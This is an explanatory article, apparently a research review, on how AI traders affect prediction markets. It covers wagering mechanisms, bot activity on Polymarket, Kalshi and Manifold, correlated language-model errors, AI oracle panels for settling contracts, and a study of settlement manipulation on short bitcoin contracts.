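If a model expects to beat the benchmark by A and stakes w, its expected payout is wA − cw², which is highest when w = A/(2c). The best stake is therefore proportional to how much the model expects to beat the benchmark by. Suppose c is 0.5, one model forecasts 80% and expects to beat the benchmark by 0.10, and another forecasts 50% and expects to beat it by 0.02. They stake 0.10 and 0.02, and the combined forecast, weighted by stake, is (0.10 × 80% + 0.02 × 50%)/0.12, or 75%. A model that expects to do worse than the benchmark stakes nothing. Under an older design, the best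 stake is always either zero or the maximum, which reveals much less about how well a model expects to do.

Each model has to learn when it has an advantage, so Luo and colleagues train a small network that reads the model's internal activations and sets its stake. They report that, on four question-answering benchmarks and one forecasting benchmark, the resulting forecasts were as accurate as those from methods that choose all the weights centrally. Wagers could let companies combine their models without revealing private data or trusting each other's claims about confidence. As with an LMSR, the operator may have to pay a subsidy, but can limit it in advance.

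A wagering mechanism doesn't require the difficult inferences in Galanis's puzzles, but it can't benefit from them either. In the hard market, each trader knows one true fact and puts the chance of Yes at 25%. Any weighted average of their forecasts is also 25%, although their facts together prove that the answer is Yes. The April teams got close to the right answer in about half of those markets by trading. Wagers are likely to work best when models have mostly the same information but differ in how well they use it. A market is more useful when the models know different things, provided they can interpret each other's trades.

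### What laboratory markets leave out

None of the traders in these experiments could do research. In a real market, AI traders have to decide what to look up and how much to spend on it, and copying the price is cheaper. In the ForecastBench tests, GPT-4.5's forecasts were almost identical to the market prices in its prompt. If every trader did this, the price would barely respond to news. A 2018 study by Brian Weller, cited by Galanis, found that algorithmic trading in shares can reduce the amount of information traders gather. The laboratory markets can't show whether language models would have the same effect, because the experimenters supplied all the information.

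AI traders that research a question before trading could also differ more from one another than ten copies of Llama answering from memory, unless most of them rely on the same few models and news sources.

Real markets also differ from the puzzles in that several traders usually have overlapping evidence, none of it conclusive, and a price can be fairly accurate without anyone making a chain of deductions. That makes real markets easier in one respect. But nobody tells the traders who knows what, and a trade may come from good information, a misread news story or a need for cash. It is unclear which difference matters more.

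Markets with only AI traders leave out people, who may have information that the models lack. Even a few well-informed traders may be enough to improve a market's forecasts. In a 2024 study of real prediction markets that use an LMSR, Frederik Bossaerts and colleagues found that only a small minority of traders were well informed, and that forecasts were more accurate in markets with such traders than in markets without them.

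*Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people improve an automated market. Traders bet on whether 30 published findings would hold up when other scientists repeated the studies. The automated traders were algorithms trained on 402 earlier replications, not language models. People from the relevant fields read the papers and traded alongside the algorithms for 12 hours, with 25 dollars per market.

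The markets with people were at least as accurate as the automated ones in four of six fields, and less accurate in marketing and education. Each field had only five studies, so one or two surprising results could account for the result in any of them. A similar experiment using language models that do their own research, with and without human traders, would be a much better guide to real markets than any test so far.

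## What have AI traders done to prices on real platforms?

Trading records don't show which accounts use a language model, so they can't show whether AI traders have made prices more or less accurate. In these records, a small number of very active accounts do most of the trading. Many of those accounts are probably automated, but the best-known automated strategies follow fixed rules and don't need a language model.

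### What the records contain

Polymarket settles trades on a public blockchain, so anyone can download them. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (Qin and Yang, 2026) collects 1.2 billion trade records from November 2022 to April 2026. Each record gives the trade's time, price, size and direction, and the addresses of the two wallets. An address doesn't reveal its owner, and one person can have several. The records also don't show whether a trader is an AI, a person or a program that follows fixed rules.

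People who count bots therefore have to guess from trading behaviour. A wallet that trades every few seconds, day and night, almost certainly belongs to a program, but that program may only compare two prices. An AI trader that researches for an hour and trades twice a day looks like a person.

Total trading volume is easy to overstate because two of the addresses in Qin and Yang's data belong to Polymarket and pass on other people's orders. Removing their records lowers the total from $61 billion to $29 billion. Someone who looks for bots by ranking wallets by volume could also mistake these two addresses for the platform's biggest bots.

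### Where the claims about bots come from

A common claim is that 5% of Polymarket's wallets are bots and that they produce 75% of its trading volume. It appears in *70% of the profits from the head wallet come from bots* (Jeff, 2026), an article from the crypto investment firm IOSG Ventures. The 5% are wallets that look like bots, whether or not they use a language model. Jeff points out that the bots' share also includes some human money, because people can use services that automatically copy a bot's trades.

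*Prediction Markets Are Turning Into a Bot Playground* (Chepkova, 2026) says that 14 of the 20 most profitable wallets on Polymarket are bots, and attributes the count to a simple review of the public leaderboard. A list of the biggest winners can't show how bots do in general, since it leaves out the bots that lost money.

Only one figure in Jeff's article is specifically about AI agents. The article gives their "return rate" as about 37%, compared with 7% to 13% for human wallets, and credits this mainly to Valory. Valory makes Polystrat, an AI agent that trades on Polymarket for its users, so it benefits if people believe that AI traders outperform humans. IOSG is not a neutral source either. The article recommends infrastructure for AI agents as the cleanest investment in the field, and gives Valory and the related agent network Olas as its model.

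It is also unclear what the 37% measures. Jeff later calls the same gap a difference in win rates, which is not the same as a difference in returns. The 37% could also be the share of AI wallets that made a profit, since Chepkova reports that only 7% to 8% of all wallets are consistently profitable, close to the lower figure for humans. If so, 63% of the AI wallets failed to make money. None of these would measure accuracy. Measuring the accuracy of the agents on Olas, or any others, would require comparing each agent's forecast with the market price at the time and then with the outcome.

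### A few hundred accounts on Kalshi

The best data on who trades come from Kalshi's election markets. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) uses anonymised records that Kalshi supplied for every account from October 4 to November 5, 2024.

| Trades made by the account | Share of users | Share of dollar volume | Return on dollars traded |
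|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 0.1% | −55.9% |
| 2 to 10 | 57.4% | 1.9% | −9.6% |
| 11 to 100 | 24.3% | 4.7% | −9.5% |
| 101 to 5,000 | 5.1% | 14.6% | −1.6% |
| More than 5,000 | 0.2% | 78.7% | +1.5% |

The most active group had a few hundred accounts. Making 5,000 trades in 33 days means about 150 a day, so most of these accounts probably used software. They also tended to hold positions on both sides of a contract, as traders do when they profit from the gap between buying and selling prices rather than from the outcome.

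The 78.7% is a share of gross volume, which counts a dollar again each time someone trades it. The same study found that the most active accounts supplied about 39% of the money spent on buying contracts that favour one party. That is still a large share for 0.2% of users, but whether they did most of the trading depends on the measure.

Crane and Strumpf conclude that the most active accounts set the price. They reason that every purchase pushes the price up, larger purchases push it further, and most of the large purchases came from these accounts. This is plausible, but they inferred it from the size of the trades and did not measure how far each group's trades moved the price.

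There is better evidence that the politics of ordinary users did not determine the price. Among accounts with up to ten trades, people from Republican areas bet more on Republicans, but there was no such relationship among accounts with more than 100 trades, weighted by dollars. Kalshi's prices for the 2024 presidential race also had a better Brier score over the last month (0.185) than three forecasting models based on polls (0.241 to 0.252). However, this was only one election, and anyone who had given Trump a higher chance would have scored better.

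If a few hundred accounts set prices, AI traders' share of wallets is a poor measure of their influence. Thousands of hobbyists' AI agents would hardly affect the price if each made ten small trades, but a handful of the biggest accounts could affect it a lot. If those accounts all relied on the same model, its mistakes would affect the price even if more than 99% of users made their own decisions.

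The study can't show whether any of this has happened. It doesn't identify any account as an AI trader, and its data are from late 2024, when the best bots were still losing to the Pro Forecasters on Metaculus. The most active accounts then probably ran on fixed rules and human judgement.

### Arbitrage and the losses of ordinary users

The fixed rules are often forms of arbitrage, which means profiting from inconsistent prices. In the last month before the 2024 election, for example, the price of a Trump win averaged 59.5 cents on Polymarket and 57.1 cents on Kalshi. A trader who bought Yes on Kalshi and No on Polymarket at those prices would have paid about 57.1 + 40.5 = 97.6 cents and received a dollar whoever won, making 2.4 cents before fees without having to predict the result.

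Arbitrage traders made about $40 million on Polymarket between April 2024 and April 2025, according to a study that Chepkova cites. Their trades bring related prices into line, which helps people who read those prices as probabilities, although consistent prices can still be wrong. Price gaps can also last for weeks, as in the election example, probably because of fees, the money that arbitrage ties up and Polymarket's formal ban on American customers.

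Other programs make money by being fast. One wallet reportedly turned $313 into $437,600 by trading 15-minute contracts on the price of bitcoin. The program behind it tracked prices on the large crypto exchanges and bought on Polymarket before the price there caught up. Polymarket introduced a fee of up to about 3% on these contracts in January 2026 to stop this, and Jeff reports that the wallet's overall win rate has since fallen from 98% to 54.7%.

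A University of Toronto study of 2.4 million Polymarket users, which Jeff cites, found that 68.8% had lost money and the top 1% took 76.5% of the profits. Profits were more concentrated in betting on the US midterm elections of November 2026. The top 1% of accounts took 91% of the profits and more than half lost money, according to research described in CBS News' *Most Polymarket users lost money betting on the U.S. midterms, report finds*. These figures don't show that AI took the money. Profits in the Kalshi data already went mainly to the most active accounts in 2024.

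### Programs and a lasting bias on Manifold

Manifold's public records show which orders came through its programming interface, so they identify automated orders, but they don't separate AI traders from simple scripts. *Crowds Believe in You* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) uses these records to compare 6,150 markets in which people asked about their own future, such as whether they would finish a thesis draft by Friday, with thousands of markets about outside events.

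Traders were too optimistic about other people's goals. The final prices of markets about goals averaged 49.4%, but only 45.0% of these markets resolved Yes. This gap of 4.4 points compares with 0.9 points in markets about outside events, and it widened to 9.4 points among markets about goals with final prices between 20% and 80%. Nearly all the markets opened at 50%, and the bias appeared within a day of trading. On the first day, traders lowered prices in markets about outside events by an average of 4.5 points, towards the rate at which such events usually happen, but lowered prices in markets about goals by only 0.8 points.

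Chen and colleagues also worked out whose orders moved prices towards the eventual outcome. The table gives the average movement in percentage points over a market's life, and a negative number means movement away from that outcome.

| Who placed the orders | Personal markets | Markets about outside events |
|---|---|---|
| The person who created the market | +10.6 | +3.5 |
| Other people | +18.7 | +34.0 |
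| Programs | −1.5 | −0.1 |

Programs placed 18% to 20% of the purchases by traders other than the market's creator, but they did not make prices more accurate overall, and in the personal markets they made prices slightly less accurate. Their purchases were about 17 percentage points less likely to be on the winning side than purchases in the same market by people who had no earlier contact with the creator.

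The programs didn't necessarily lose mana, since that also depends on the prices they paid. A program that posts standing offers will often buy from someone who knows more, which is a cost of providing liquidity. But the numbers are a reason not to assume that more automation means better prices.

The bias also shows no sign of disappearing as AI improves. The gap between personal markets and markets about outside events was 3.1 points for markets created up to 2023 and 4.2 points for those created since, a difference well within the margin of error. Personal markets priced at 50% resolved Yes only 39% of the time, a pattern that seems simple enough for AI traders to remove.

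There are at least two reasons why they might not have. The first is that there may be little to gain from exploiting the bias. In the typical personal market, traders other than the creator spent 383 mana in total. Those who bet on No earned only 0.8 points per share more than they did on No bets at the same price in other markets, with a margin of error of about 3.5 points.

The second reason is that most of the missing information is private. The best evidence about whether someone will finish their thesis is how much they have written, which only they know and an AI can't find by searching the web. Chen and colleagues found that in personal markets, the person's own orders supplied 38% of the price movement towards the outcome, compared with 9% for the creators of markets about outside events. A person's public record of past goals added nothing detectable to the price. Correcting the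 final prices with a formula fitted to earlier markets improved the Brier score by only 1.5%, which could be chance.

### Do shared AI errors reach human forecasts?

AI could also affect prices through people who ask a chatbot before they bet. If they ask different models that make the same mistakes, their errors will be correlated even though each person decides alone.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast 568 Metaculus questions that had already resolved. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. By the formula for the effective number of forecasters, three models with errors this correlated are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones.

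That overstates the problem, because Spiro measured errors against the outcome, which raises the correlation. As a rough correction, suppose the Metaculus crowd's Brier score on these questions, 0.084, reflects uncertainty that nobody could have removed. The rest of the models' errors then have a correlation of around 0.5, closer to the 0.40 that Begin and colleagues found between different small models. That correlation is still high enough that asking a second chatbot adds fairly little.

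Spiro then looked at 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. If people had started copying language models, the crowd's forecasts should have moved towards the models' forecasts by more than the outcome alone would explain. For every ten points of difference between the model's forecast and the crowd's earlier one, the crowd moved 0.23 points towards the model (95% interval −0.27 to 0.73), which is not distinguishable from zero. Spiro warns that the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

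The interval rules out a large effect, but only for a short and early period. Spiro took the crowd's first forecast after February 1, 2023, when ChatGPT had been out for about two months, and used forecasts from later models as a proxy for ChatGPT's influence. The test therefore provides very little evidence about 2026, when many good forecasters use AI for research.

A third test compared the topics on which people and models were too optimistic or pessimistic. The two patterns were similar before ChatGPT's release (a correlation of 0.87) but not afterwards (−0.28). Spiro suggests that the models learned their biases from people. That may be true, but each correlation is based on only five topics, and the second on only 60 questions.

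### Reasons to expect better prices

The simplest argument for AI traders is that they can correct pricing mistakes faster. Programs that follow fixed rules can already react to a change in the bitcoin price, but they can't read a court ruling and work out what it means for a contract, which a language model can do at any hour.

The other main argument is that AI traders can cover markets that people neglect. Prices in these markets can be less accurate, as they were for Kalshi's 2024 contracts on individual House districts. The contracts opened six days before the election, and people bought only $236,000 worth across 24 districts. FiveThirtyEight's forecasts had a better Brier score (0.192) than Kalshi's prices (0.241). Kalshi scored slightly better in the Senate races, where people bought about $10 million worth of contracts.

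An AI trader could have made the House prices more accurate just by looking up FiveThirtyEight's public forecasts and betting on them. Crane and Strumpf calculate that a trader who did this with one contract per district per day would have earned 58 cents per dollar before fees. These results come from 24 races over six days and could be due to chance, because a national polling error affects many districts at once. But they fit the earlier finding that AI forecasts do best against prices in new or quiet markets.

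### Reasons to expect worse prices

One concern is that AI traders may share errors, as the laboratory markets with copies of one model illustrate. Another is that they may contribute less new information. Shimao (2026) examines this second concern in *The opposing informational effects of AI trading*, using a mathematical model of an asset market.

In the model, every trader sees the same public data and also has a private clue, such as a conversation with a company's supplier. The strength of a trader's response to the clue is

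response = β / (γ × v)

where β is how much the clue changes the trader's forecast, γ is how cautious the trader is, and v is the uncertainty that remains. Better AI extracts more from public data, so the clue adds less and β falls. Uncertainty also falls, which encourages larger trades. Shimao proves that, under certain conditions, the first effect is stronger.

For example, suppose the payoff is the sum of a business condition and pure chance, and the clue measures the condition with some error. If the condition, the chance part and the error each have a variance of 1, β is 0.50 and v is 1.50. If better analysis of public data halves the variance of the condition, β falls to 0.33 and v to 1.33. The response to the clue then falls by a quarter, so other people can learn less about the clue from the price.

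At the same time, the price becomes more useful to people who can't analyze the public data themselves, because it now reflects what the AI found there. In one of Shimao's simulated markets, the spread of advanced AI reduced the information that prices add by 13% for someone with equally good tools and increased it by 36% for someone with simpler ones.

Evidence from outside the simulations is limited. Shimao gave two OpenAI models the same financial data and a made-up private estimate of a company's earnings. When both models could also see past share returns, the newer one, GPT-6.1 Sol, changed its forecast about 6% less in response to the estimate than GPT-5.2 did. The theory predicts this result, but the test covered 50 cases and involved no trading.

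The theory may not fully apply to prediction markets. If a trader always moves an LMSR price to what it believes, a clue that multiplies the odds of an event by four will also multiply the odds in the price by four, regardless of the public data. Shimao's effect requires traders who limit their bets because of risk, and random trading that makes their motives hard to infer. Both seem likely on Kalshi and Polymarket, but these studies didn't measure how much they matter there.

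The last worry is that people will leave. Informed traders need someone to trade with, and the losers on Kalshi were mostly casual traders. A theorem by Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey, which Crane and Strumpf cite, implies that fully rational traders who start from the same beliefs wouldn't trade at all. If casual traders leave because they keep losing to AI traders, the AI traders would have to profit from each other, and expensive research would no longer pay for itself. The people who leave might also include those with private knowledge, such as a thesis writer on Manifold.

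There is no clear sign yet that people are leaving, and trading on Kalshi and Polymarket was still growing fast in early 2026. But volume can grow while people leave if programs trade more with each other. A platform could also keep research worthwhile by paying for it directly, as the operator of a market that uses the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR) does.

### When AI decides the outcome

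AI can also affect prices through settlement. Polymarket mostly uses a system called UMA to settle questions that involve judgement. Someone proposes an answer and puts down a deposit, and the answer stands unless another person challenges it within a set period. About 1.5% of proposals lead to a dispute, and holders of UMA's tokens vote on the outcome.

Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, tested whether a panel of language models could determine the outcomes of prediction market questions. Three fairly small models, GPT-5 Nano, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B, received the same search results and used them to resolve 1,189 Kalshi questions.

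| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Vote weighted by each model's confidence | 83.43% |
| Best single model | 82.42% |
| Debate between the models | about 76% |

The weighted vote beat the best single model by just 12 questions, which would be statistically significant only if the two methods disagreed on fewer than about 40 questions. The models' errors had correlations of 0.53 to 0.69, so a vote could not add much. Debate made the results worse, which Kota attributes to models with correct answers switching to wrong answers that other models gave confidently.

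An error rate of 17% would be far too high for real money, and it would distort prices long before settlement. If an event has probability p and the panel gets the answer wrong with probability e in either direction, a contract is worth

p × (1 − e) + (1 − p) × e

If the panel's error rate, e, is 17%, a contract on a certain event is worth 83 cents, and one on an event with a 90% chance is worth 76 cents. Traders using the same models as the panel could also predict some of its mistakes. The price would then move towards the panel's eventual answer, whether or not it was true.

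Kota suggests using the panel only when all three models agree with high confidence. The models did so on 47% of the questions, and the panel was right on 97.87% of those. People would decide the rest. Newer models would presumably make fewer errors, but a platform would still have to check that traders couldn't predict the remaining ones.

Settlement can also go wrong when the rules are clear and no judgement is involved. In February 2026, Polymarket launched a contract on whether the price of bitcoin would rise over a five-minute period. Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, found that some traders apparently bought or sold bitcoin itself in the last seconds to make their side win.

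After the launch, the net flow of orders on Binance, the largest crypto exchange, rose by about 50% in the last ten seconds of each period. The price then partly reversed within ten seconds, which would not happen if the orders reflected real news. Dai and colleagues classified the tenth of periods with the most unusual late trading as manipulated. In those periods, when the late orders went against a side priced at a 90% to 100% chance of winning, that side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in normal periods.

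In the manipulated periods, 821 wallets gained $8.2 million over about two months, while ordinary traders lost $7.6 million. These wallets were picked for their profits, so the gains alone don't prove that every owner manipulated the price. The price reversals are better evidence of manipulation, as is the contrast with Polymarket's 15-minute contract, where late order flow rose by only about 7%. Nothing connects these wallets to AI, but an AI trader with an excellent forecast of the bitcoin price could still have lost to them.

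In August 2026, Polymarket began to settle the contract on an average price, and soon set the averaging period to the final 60 seconds. Orders in the last ten seconds now move the settlement price a sixth as much as before. The same method identified 921 wallets that made $7.4 million from manipulated periods in the 79 days before the change. Those wallets made $8,000 in the 79 days after it.
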